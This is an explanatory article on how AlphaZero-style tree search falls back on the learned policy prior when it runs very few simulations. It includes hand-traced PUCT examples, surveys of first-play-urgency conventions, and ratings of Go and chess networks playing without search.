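# Tree search with very few simulations: how AlphaZero, MuZero and Gumbel MuZero fall back on the learned policy

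## What the networks supply and what the search adds

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind published in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind later built two related programs, MuZero and Gumbel MuZero. In all three, a neural network immediately suggests a move based on its training, and a tree search then tries out continuations, which can lead to a different move. The search is the slow part, and the user can set how long it runs. With a minute per move, AlphaZero beat a world-champion chess program without losing a game. With almost no search, the choice of move depends mostly on what the network learned in training.

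Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero one network with two outputs. The first is a probability for every move, for example 0.5 for a certain pawn push, 0.2 for a knight move and small probabilities for the rest. These probabilities are called the policy prior because the network produces them before any search. The second output, the value, estimates how the game will end on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). People usually speak of a policy network and a value network, although the two share most of their layers. A program can also skip the search and choose moves from the policy prior alone, which is called network-only play.

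### One simulation at a time

The search keeps a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Each simulation is one pass down this tree to a new position and has four steps.

Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly selects the move that scores best under a rule called PUCT, which adds the move's average value so far to a bonus that grows with the policy prior and shrinks as the move is visited more. When this path reaches a position that isn't in the stored tree, the program expands the tree by adding the position and evaluates it with the network. Older tree searches, which had no value network, often played the game on from there with random or semi-random moves and recorded the result, a method that *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) describes. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead of playing on.

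The last step, the backup, passes the new value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average value. Suppose a move has three visits averaging 0.50 and the fourth simulation returns −0.30. Its new average is (3 × 0.50 − 0.30) / 4 = 0.30. In a two-player game, the value's sign flips at each level because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives an example of search correcting the network's first preference. The network initially favours a move that wins a pawn. After a few simulations of that line, the search reaches a dangerous reply by the opponent. The move's average value drops, and later simulations go to a safer alternative.

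When the simulations run out, AlphaZero chooses its move using the visit counts at the root. In a match it plays the move with the most visits. In training it usually draws a move at random in proportion to the visits, so that its games vary. Some programs instead choose the move with the highest average value, but an average based on one visit may be a fluke. In a short search, visit counts are also flawed because the prior helped to decide where the visits went, so the counts partly reflect the prior. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) points out that if the search finds a good move late, it may need many more simulations before the counts catch up.

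AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in and uses them to work out each new position in the tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which has no built-in rules and searches inside a model that it learned from experience, so it can also play Atari video games. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gumbel MuZero, which changes how the search chooses among the actions at the root so that even a very short search can improve on the prior.

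### How searches end up inside the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. The program plays itself, with a full search before every move, and for each position it stores two things: the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network's outputs, the prior p and the value v, to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

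The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The sum, taken over all moves a, pulls the prior towards the visit shares. The remaining term only keeps the weights θ from growing large. The updated network guides the next games, and the searches in those games supply new targets. This continues for 700,000 training steps.

If the prior gives a move 10 percent and a search of 800 simulations visits it 480 times, the training target for that move is 60 percent. After enough such corrections, the network gives the move a high probability before any search, and does the same for similar moves in similar positions. The prior is therefore a summary of earlier searches; *BRExIt* (2022) calls it a distillation of them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) described the same loop as "expert iteration", with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice.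 The search needs the network to generalise across positions, because on its own it finds strong moves for one position but learns nothing that carries over to the next game, a limit that *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) stresses.

Researchers call this kind of planning "amortized" because a large computation done once, during training, helps with every later decision. AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games, with 800 simulations behind each move. After training, a single run of the network returns some of what a search would have found, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

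The network learns only part of what the search finds. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tests AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to list every position. AlphaZero played perfectly with search but considerably worse without it, so even in this small game the network had not stored a complete solution. The proposed explanation is that search corrects the prior's mistakes during training, which leaves little pressure for the prior itself to become perfect. That seems plausible, but the test was hard on the prior because the search-free player drew its moves at random from the prior's probabilities. If a losing move had even a small probability, the player sometimes chose it and lost.

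In board games, the value output learns from final results rather than from searches. In Atari, where a game can last half an hour, MuZero trains it on the points scored over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, so the value output there also reflects earlier searches.

### Budgets, and what counts as few

The search usually runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Go on a 19x19 board has 362 actions (361 points and a pass), while Atari games have at most 18. An even split would give each action between two and three simulations in Go or in an Atari game with all 18 actions, but the search does not split them evenly.

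Whether a simulation budget is small depends on those action counts. Sixteen simulations could try nearly every Atari action once, but in Go they could try less than 5 percent of the moves on an empty board. A budget can reasonably be called small when it does not exceed the number of available actions, because the search then has little or no room to try each one and return to the best. Danihelka and colleagues frame their problem this way, and note that ordinary AlphaZero works well with many simulations.

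According to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, AlphaZero's visit shares approximate an ideal compromise between the prior and the values found by the search, and the prior's weight in that compromise shrinks as the search gets longer. If the ideal stays fixed during the search, each action's share (counted with one extra visit per action) differs from it by at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. This limit is 0.25 for Atari at 50 simulations and 0.31 for Go at 800. For Go at 16 simulations it is 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. These limits are worst cases. If a sharp prior puts nearly all its weight on three moves, the search effectively has far fewer moves to compare, and 16 simulations may be ample, provided the right move is among the three.

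The acting budget is the number of simulations a trained agent may run before each action, and the training budget is the number run per move while the network is still learning. The two can differ greatly. AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per move, but in its chess matches it examined about 80,000 positions a second for up to a minute, or several million in total.

The distinction between training and acting budgets matters most when the acting budget is the smaller one. A network trained at 800 simulations per move and then allowed only two still has a prior that summarises the long searches. A network trained from scratch at two simulations per move learns its prior from searches that are hardly better than the prior itself, so the prior may gain nothing from them. A finding that "a few simulations are enough" could refer to either situation, and evidence for one does not support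 the other.

Good experiments vary the simulation budget for either training or acting and hold the other fixed. Danihelka and colleagues trained agents on a small Go board with budgets from 2 to 200 simulations and tested every agent with 800, so that any difference came from training. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a single trained network at many acting budgets, and also trained several networks at different budgets and tested each with 50 simulations.

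### Measuring reliance on the prior

One way to measure how much an agent relies on its prior is to count how often the search selects the action the prior ranked first. With a single simulation this always happens, because the search has only queried the policy network. The rate should generally fall as the number of simulations grows, since the search has more chances to select a different action.

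High agreement between the search and the learned policy may mean that the search was too short to overturn bad suggestions, or that the suggestions were right. Counting agreements also gives every position equal weight. If the search changes only five moves in a hundred, the agent looks almost wholly dependent on the policy, but those five moves may decide the game.

The other measure is how much strength an agent loses without search. Braun trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, at limited settings. The results are in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 500-point lead wins about 95 percent of the time. The network rated 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. About half of the total gain came from the first 100 searches.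 The exact split is uncertain because each rating is based on 100 games and depends somewhat on the opponent. Against a weaker Stockfish, the 100-search player rated only 2,328. Still, removing even this modest search lowered the rating by at least 600 points.

The measured contribution of search depends on how the network picks a move when it plays alone. It can take the move with the highest probability or draw one at random. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, rated the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, at 2,268 when it took the top move and at 1,367 when it drew at random. Part of the apparent gain from search can therefore come from comparing it with a network that picks moves at random.

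It helps to have both measures, because the agreement rate indicates whether a decision came from the learned policy or the search, and the loss of strength indicates whether the difference affected how well the program played.

### A cached policy and a cached value

A cached quantity is one that an agent learned earlier and reuses without recomputing it. AlphaZero-type networks have two, a cached policy and a cached value. These are trained on different targets, so they can be inconsistent with each other for the same position.

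Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but ranked another move first in its final output. In 97.0 percent of these, the value output gave better winning chances to the position after the right move than to the position after the policy's move, so comparing those two positions would have corrected the error. The selection included only puzzles the policy got wrong, so this figure doesn't show whether the value output is better than the policy in general. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports the opposite failure in a tic-tac-toe position where the policy picks a winning move but the value predicts a loss.

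Experimenters can test the learned policy and value separately. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a study of chess networks, tested three versions of AlphaZero. The first chose moves using only the policy. The second used only the value, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move that led to the best one. The third was the normal program with 400 simulations.

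In a short search, the prior largely decides which moves to examine, and the value network evaluates them. Three simulations give at most three evaluations, all of them learned estimates unless the game is about to end. In that case AlphaZero uses the true result from the rules, while MuZero still relies on its network. An agent with a tiny budget therefore falls back on a handful of learned value estimates as well as its prior.

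Policy improvement means that the action chosen after search is worth at least as much, on average, as one drawn from the prior. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states explicitly that AlphaZero's search achieves this only if the value estimates are accurate enough. If they are not, a few simulations can lead the agent away from a good move.

A longer search also uses the value network, but it averages evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. Averaging only three evaluations cancels much less of the error. Even a longer search can't average away an error that the network makes about every position of a certain type, unless it goes deep enough to reach positions of another type or the end of the game.

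## The first hundred simulations of AlphaZero, traced by hand

PUCT, the rule that picks the next move to simulate, is simple enough to work through with a calculator. Doing so shows how much of a short search merely repeats the prior.

### The formula

In the form that Danihelka and colleagues use, the score of a move a is:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(1 + N) / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value returned by the simulations that have gone through the move so far.
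- P(a) is the policy prior for the move.
- n(a) is the move's visit count.
- N is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position.
- c is the exploration constant, which sets how much the prior counts against the values.

Everything after the plus sign is the bonus. Because N is under the square root, a move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves. A move with no visits has no average, so the basic version of the program assigns it a value of 0.

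Schrittwieser and colleagues let c rise slightly during the search, using c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652). The log term adds about 0.005 after a hundred simulations and 0.04 after 800, so c is about 1.25 in a short search.

AlphaZero's designers seem to have found the PUCT rule by experiment rather than deriving it from first principles, according to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025), and it has since become standard. It builds on an older rule, UCB1, which has no prior and uses a bonus proportional to √(log N / (1 + n)). PUCT's bonus grows faster with N, the total number of visits, and shrinks faster with n, the number of visits to the move itself.

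Under PUCT, if every move has the same value, the visits end up roughly proportional to the prior, as Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the open-source Go program KataGo. So a search that finds no difference between the moves returns approximately the probabilities it started with, which matters a great deal for short searches.

### Eight simulations in a good position

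Take a position with four legal moves.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The network gives a high probability to move 1, which is decent, and only 5% to move 4, which is by far the best. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every simulation of a move returns its true value. Real evaluations are noisier, so the search has an easier task here than in practice.

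Before the first simulation, N is 0 and every move has a value of 0, so the scores are 1.25 times the priors and move 1 has the highest, 0.75. Before the second simulation, move 1 has one visit and an average value of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.60 × √2 / 2 = 1.030. The table gives the scores before each of the first eight simulations.

| Simulation | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move simulated |
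|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.030 | 0.442 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.541 | 0.217 | 0.108 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.699 | 0.280 | 0.140 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.806 | 0.765 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.783 | 0.827 | 0.331 | 0.165 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.892 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 2 |

The first six simulations all go to move 1, which the network already preferred. Move 1's score falls as its bonus shrinks, while move 2's score climbs and overtakes it at the seventh simulation. After eight simulations the visit counts are 6, 2, 0 and 0, and the program plays move 1, as it would have done without any search.

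The search first tries move 3 at simulation 30. It first tries move 4 at simulation 94, when the other three moves have 69, 19 and 5 visits. That simulation returns a value of 0.90, and the search then selects move 4 in every simulation for a long while.

The delay follows from the formula. While move 4 has no visits, its score is 1.25 × 0.05 × √(1 + N). The search can't try move 4 until this exceeds the score of move 1, which is always above 0.50. That requires √(1 + N) to be greater than 8, which rules out the first 64 simulations. The actual wait is longer because move 1 still has some bonus left.

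More generally, suppose the search has already tried a move worth V, and V is positive. Then simulation number k can go to an untried move only if that move's prior is above V / (c√k). With V at 0.50 and c at 1.25, a search of 16 simulations can't reach any move with a prior of 10 percent or less. The cutoff falls to 5.7 percent with 50 simulations and about 1.4 percent with 800. Halving a move's prior quadruples the minimum number of simulations needed to reach it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* notes in passing that the search needs many simulations before it samples some actions even once.

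### The same position with a bad favourite

Now change one number. Move 1 is worth −0.40 instead of 0.50, and the network still gives it 60 percent.

The first simulation goes to move 1 as before, since the search has no estimate of its value yet, and returns −0.40. Move 1's score for the second simulation is −0.40 + 0.530 = 0.130, against 0.442 for move 2, so the second simulation goes to move 2 and returns 0.45. At the third simulation, move 2 scores 0.721 and move 1 scores 0.250, so move 2 gets a second visit. With a budget of three simulations, the program now plays move 2.

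The best possible switch would have improved the result by 1.30, from −0.40 to 0.90. Just three simulations were enough to gain 0.85 of that 1.30.

The search returns to move 1 at simulations 7 and 15 because the move's bonus keeps growing. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) shows the same pattern in a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The search never abandons the worse machine, but the share of tries that go to it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of tries.

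In this version, the search first tries the best move, move 4, at simulation 65 instead of 94. That is still too late for an agent that has only three simulations, or even thirty. When the search rejects the prior's first choice, it goes to the prior's second choice.

So a very small search can reject the network's favourite move, but it will rarely find a good move that the network rates low. The search examines the favourite first, and a single low evaluation can be enough to reject it. PUCT doesn't try an unpromising move until it has examined the likelier ones many times, so a handful of simulations will almost certainly miss a good move near the bottom of the network's ranking.

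The search rejected move 1 this quickly because the move's first evaluation showed that it was bad. Often the problem lies a few moves deeper, as in Braun's example of the move that wins a pawn. Suppose instead that the first three visits to move 1 return 0.50 and every later visit returns −0.40. The search tries move 2 at the fifth simulation, but move 2 does not have more visits than move 1 until the eleventh, so a program limited to eight simulations would still play move 1.

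### What value should an untried move have?

The traces above depend on several settings that published descriptions often leave to a footnote or the code. The table below shows the results of rerunning the original example, with move 1 worth 0.50, and changing one setting at a time.

| Change | First visit to move 2 | First visit to move 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 94 |
| Exploration constant of 2 | 5 | 54 |
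| KataGo's value for untried moves | 4 | 36 |
| Values on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0 is a loss | 10 | later than 144 |
| All four true values lower by 1 | 2 | 5 |

The value the program gives to an untried move, which engine programmers call first play urgency, has the largest effects. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes the trade-off. A high value makes the search try every move once before it returns to any, while a low one lets it stay with the first move that turns out well.

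The last row of the table subtracts 1 from every value. The differences between the moves stay the same, but the search now finds move 4 at the fifth simulation instead of the ninety-fourth. Every other move is now worth −0.50 or less, so an untried move, with its assumed value of 0, looks better than the ones already tried. The search tries all four moves within five simulations. Whether a short search explores therefore depends on whether the player is winning, which is unrelated to how reliable the prior is.

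This is lucky with only four moves, but mostly wasteful in a game with hundreds. *What the FPU?* (2024), a programmer's blog post, describes an AlphaZero-style program for five-in-a-row in which the second player, who starts at a disadvantage, kept giving single visits to hundreds of hopeless moves. The post estimates that this could use up more than 200 of the 400 to 800 simulations available.

To find a better guess, the same programmer collected about 100,000 positions from the program's self-play games. A fit to this data put a move's value at roughly 0.7 times the position's value, plus 0.4 times the prior, minus 0.2. For a move with a 5 percent prior, that gives 0.17 in a position worth 0.50 and −0.53 in a position worth −0.50. By this estimate, a guess of zero is somewhat too low for unlikely moves when the player is ahead and much too high when the player is behind. The fit comes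 from one program and one game, so the exact coefficients shouldn't be reused elsewhere.

The published programs handle it differently:

- **AlphaZero** gives an untried move a value of 0. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written by the Leela Chess Zero project, takes this to mean a draw, since AlphaZero's values run from −1 to +1. *What the FPU?* reads the code in the same way.
- **MuZero** also uses 0, but on a different scale. In games without fixed limits on the score, it rescales the averages so that the lowest value in the tree so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An untried move then counts as equal to the worst thing the search has seen.
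- **Leela Chess Zero** starts from the value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. Lc0 also has a setting that replaces this with a fixed number.
- **KataGo** does much the same as Leela. It subtracts 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the tried moves.

The AlphaZero entry is somewhat uncertain. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that values in two-player games lie between 0 and 1, and Danihelka and colleagues use the same range to describe AlphaZero's rule. On that scale, giving an untried move a value of 0 treats it as a certain loss.

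If 0 means a loss, no move can be valued below an untried one, so the search is slower to leave a bad favourite. In the version of the example where move 1 is a blunder, the search would first try move 2 at the fifth simulation instead of the second, and move 2 would take the lead in visits at the ninth instead of the third. Predicting what an AlphaZero-style program does with four simulations therefore requires knowing which convention its code follows.

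MuZero's rescaling causes a further problem in very short searches. If the only averages in the tree are 0.50 and 0.45, they are rescaled to 1 and 0. A trivial difference between two moves then has the largest effect the rule allows, until the search finds more extreme values and the rescaled averages move closer together.

In the example, KataGo's rule brings the first visit to move 4 forward from simulation 94 to 36 if the position's own value stays at 0.50, because an untried move now gets credit for the position being good. The search can still veto move 1 after one bad result. If the network rates the position at 0.50 and the first visit to move 1 returns −0.40, the average falls to 0.05 and untried moves get a value of about −0.10. Move 2 then scores 0.34 against 0.13 for move 1, so the search still switches to move 2 at the second simulation.

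Even so, a tiny search has far fewer than 36 simulations. A more accurate starting value also doesn't guarantee stronger play. *What the FPU?* notes that AlphaZero did very well with a crude starting value of zero, and that a better guess could reduce useful exploration, although engine developers have found the setting worth tuning.

### The exploration constant and the first simulation

In the example, raising c makes the search try moves other than the network's favourite sooner, even though it gives the prior's bonus more weight. With c at 2, the search first tries move 2 at the fifth simulation and move 4 at the fifty-fourth. With KataGo's constant of 1.1 and everything else unchanged, it doesn't try move 2 until the eighth simulation. The bonus for an untried move grows with c while move 1's value stays at 0.50, so the minimum wait before trying a new move is inversely proportional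 to the square of c.

The drawback of a larger constant is that the search gives less weight to the values it finds, so it spreads its visits according to the prior for longer, even after those values indicate that some moves are poor.

The formula above has 1 + N under the square root, but Schrittwieser and colleagues, and Frankston and Howard, write it with N alone. In their version, the bonus before the first simulation is 0 for every move because N is 0, so all the scores are tied at zero whatever the prior. This affects only the first simulation, but that is at least half of the search when the budget is one or two.

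The program's tie-breaking rule then picks the move. If ties go to the first move on the list, the example comes out the same for all eight simulations. But *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), DeepMind code for a version of MuZero that handles chance events such as dice rolls, breaks ties in favour of the highest-numbered action, which is move 4 in the example. A search starting from zero visits would try move 4 first, get 0.90, try it again, and play it after two simulations.

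This would be the right move only because of how the moves happen to be numbered. With a different numbering, the first simulation could go to a poor move, and a program with a budget of one simulation would play it even if its prior were close to zero. The usual assumption that a single simulation reproduces the network's first choice holds only if the code avoids this tie, for example by counting the evaluation of the starting position as a visit.

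### Adding noise to the prior

During training, AlphaZero mixes random probabilities into the prior at the root so that it sometimes examines moves the network would neglect. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α. When α is small, most of the random probability lands on a few moves. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with smaller values for games with more legal moves. KataGo's mixture is 75 percent network and 25 percent noise.

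Suppose a lucky draw of the noise gives 0.80 to move 4 and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to the other three. Move 4's prior rises from 0.05 to 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.2375, and move 1's falls to 0.475. The search now tries move 4 at the seventh simulation, and by the thirteenth it has more visits than move 1.

With an unlucky draw, move 4 gets nothing from the noise and its prior falls to 0.0375, so the search does not try it before simulation 114. Over millions of training games, the lucky draws can be enough for the network to learn about the move. They help much less in a single decision, where the noise is more likely to land on a bad move than on a good one. Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise can make an optimal policy worse, and KataGo turns it off in its fast searches to play as strongly as possible.

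Even when noise gives a good move its first visit, the search can still miss it. Wu saw cases in which the first evaluation was poor and the move got no more visits. During training, KataGo therefore forces extra visits on any root move that has had at least one. The minimum is the square root of 2 × P × N, where P is the move's prior with noise included and N is the number of simulations so far. For a move with a prior of 0.05 after 100 simulations, that is about three visits. This gives the search some chance to correct a poor first evaluation, but it doesn't help moves that have never been visited.

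### Playing the most visited move

In matches AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so a good move that the search finds late takes even longer to be chosen. After 100 simulations of the original example, the visit counts are 69, 19, 5 and 7, and the program plays move 1. The search has estimated move 4 at 0.90 since simulation 94, when a program that chose by average value would have switched to it. Move 4 becomes the most visited only at simulation 163.

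Choosing by visit count also delays the rejection of a bad move. In the case where move 1 looks fine for three visits and then turns out to be a blunder, move 1 has 5 visits after eight simulations and move 2 has 3. Move 2 is the better of the two and already has the higher average value, 0.45 against 0.14, but move 1 still has more visits because of its prior and its good early evaluations.

When AlphaZero draws its moves at random, as it does in training, a short search can make the policy worse. After eight simulations of the original example, it plays move 1 three times in four and move 2 otherwise, which is worth 0.4875 on average. Drawing directly from the prior would have been worth 0.4975. The search result is slightly worse because move 4 was never simulated, which removed the small chance of playing it. Danihelka and colleagues prove the general point with an even smaller example.

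In Atari games, MuZero makes these draws less random as training goes on. It raises the visit counts to a power before converting them into probabilities. The power is 1 for the first half of training, then 2, then 4. With counts of 6 and 2, the chance of playing move 1 rises from 75 to 90 and then to about 99 percent. A move with no visits always has zero chance of being played.

There is a little practical evidence that choosing the move by value instead helps. RedBedHed, in *PUCT and Mate Evaluation for Monte-Carlo Alpha-Beta*, a post on a chess programming forum, reports spending nearly a month on a "bug" that made an engine give away pieces in the endgame. The cause was choosing by visits, and switching to the highest value fixed it. But this is one person's experience with an unusual engine, whose priors came from a conventional chess search rather than a trained policy network.

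The worked example is also biased in favour of choosing by value, because every evaluation in it is exactly right. With a real value network, a search that tries ten moves once each and plays the one with the highest result will tend to pick a move the network has overrated. Choosing by visit count guards against this, because a move has to keep a good average over many simulations to build up a lead. With only three or four simulations, no move can do that, so the program has to rely on either the prior or one or two unconfirmed estimates from the value network.

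## Go and chess networks playing with no search

With no simulations, an AlphaZero-type program plays the move its policy network ranks first. As the number of simulations falls, the program's play tends towards this, so the network's strength without search roughly indicates how well the program plays with very little search. Two or three simulations can still lead to a worse move than the network's first choice if the value estimates are bad.

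### AlphaGo Zero's bare network

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017 shortly before AlphaZero, trained with 1,600 simulations per move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered it in a tournament both with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, probably on the order of ten thousand simulations, it rated 5,185 Elo. The network alone, playing its most probable move without searching, rated 3,055.

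By the standard Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the bare network would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody played that many games, so the figure is an extrapolation and at best indicates the order of magnitude. (The formula printed in the paper would give one in 206, but it has e where the usual formula has 10. It also contradicts the paper's own statement that a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning.)

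Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength, but its network was a strong player even without it. The network alone rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. Going by their ratings, the network would win about three games in eight against AlphaGo Fan and about one in fifty against AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

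### Policy, value and search in chess

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, reports a tournament that included the three versions of AlphaZero and the same three versions of an older Leela network, T82. Each pair played 400 games. The table gives the Elo ratings, with the share of 10,000 chess puzzles solved in brackets.

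| | AlphaZero | Leela T82 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1,777 (56.1%) | 2,292 (88.6%) |
| Value only | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,418 (95.9%) |
| 400 simulations | 2,470 (95.6%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |

AlphaZero's policy would score about 2 percent against the same program with 400 simulations, counting a draw as half a win. Leela's policy would score about 4 percent. These gaps are much smaller in rating points than the one in Go, but the Go search ran far longer, and frequent draws between strong chess players keep their ratings closer together. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the range between no search and a long one by running a single MuZero network with increasing numbers of simulations.

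### Checking every move once is already a search

The policy-only player runs the network once, on the current position. The value-only player runs it on the position after each legal move, which amounts to a tree search one move deep.

The value-only player also differs from a small search. Unlike a short PUCT search, it ignores the prior and evaluates every legal move exactly once. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so the player makes about 30 evaluations, more than a ten-simulation tree search does. On an empty Go board it would make 362.

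The value-only player beat the policy-only player in both pairs, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Looking one move ahead evidently helped it more than the risk of picking an overrated move hurt it. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports a similar advantage on puzzles, typically about 150 points, and adds that value play is quite a bit slower. These results don't show that the value output has learned more about chess than the policy output, because the value-only player also sees the board after each move and uses about 30 times the computation.

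The study's network has 270 million parameters and learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish. It takes a position and one candidate move and estimates the chance of winning, so it has to run once per legal move. It never works out the position that follows the move, which makes it a borderline case of playing "without search", as the study's original title puts it. Its rating was 2,299 in the tournament and 2,895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess.

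Without search, the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves all looked like certain wins, it could alternate between winning plans because nothing carried over from one move to the next. For the online games, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves if the network gave them all winning chances above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. The 2,895 rating therefore includes a little help from conventional search.

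### How strong the best network is now

Network-only play has improved since those results, which date from 2017 and 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Leela network with 191 million parameters, trained on games that an earlier Leela network played with a search of 600 positions per move. It rated 2,374 using its policy alone and 2,466 using its value alone, each plus or minus about 37 points. The tournament's rating scale was set by keeping the 270-million-parameter network at 2,299, so the ratings should be roughly comparable with those in the table above.

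If so, the new network, evaluating each legal move once, is about as strong as the 2017 AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Its policy alone, at one network run per move, is only about 100 points behind. A larger and better-trained network now does work that once needed a search during the game. Search still helps the newer networks. Leela used this design with its full search to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

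Training the network specifically for play without search has added only a little strength so far. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that Leela's policy is trained to match search visit counts, which are a noisy guide to the best move when no search will follow. The training positions also came from games played with search, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions. They therefore trained the network further on games against itself with no search. After two thousand training steps, their highest-rated version had gained 17 rating points, give or take 8, and scored 52 percent over 1,000 games against the original. They chose it from many variants, so part of the gain is probably luck.

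These numbers are hard to translate into human playing strength. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention a bot using only a Leela policy that passed a rating of 2,600 on Lichess in blitz and rapid games. Sandmann and colleagues ran the T82 policy on the same site, where it reached 2,099 in blitz. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela policy won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Their caution seems right, and five games against one opponent are weak evidence against it.

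### Is the network just remembering?

A chess network without search cannot play only by recalling moves that worked in the same positions during training, because chess has so many positions that almost every game soon reaches a new one. In the 2024 study, the largest network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

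It is harder to rule out a weaker version, in which the network has learned thousands of rules of thumb, such as "a knight that attacks king and queen at once is usually good", and applies them to new positions without considering what happens next. Playing strength alone can't settle this, since enough good rules might produce strong play, so Jenner and colleagues examined the network's internal computations.

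They studied T82's policy, a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers, so they could test whether the activations for squares involved in future moves affect the present choice.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a much smaller network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them. They then kept only the puzzles where Leela gave every correct move by the solver a probability of at least 50 percent, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead chooses the knight move because it makes that checkmate possible.

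The main experiment had three steps:

1. Change one detail of the position, such as adding a pawn, so that the best move is no longer good. The researchers picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice and barely affected the small network's, to avoid obvious differences.
2. Run Leela on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations on a single square with those from the changed position.
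3. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the landing square of the player's *second* move (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among the squares that weren't obviously relevant averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent. So the network's choice of the knight move depends heavily on information it holds about h4, which no piece will reach until two half-moves later.

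They also found a path for that information. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from one square to another. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the second move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Other heads followed the way particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked the heads that would show what the moved piece could do from its future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

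Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that reads a fact from the network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it identified the landing square of the player's second move 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned. The probe result alone shows only that the activations contain this information, but the replacement experiment shows that the network uses it.

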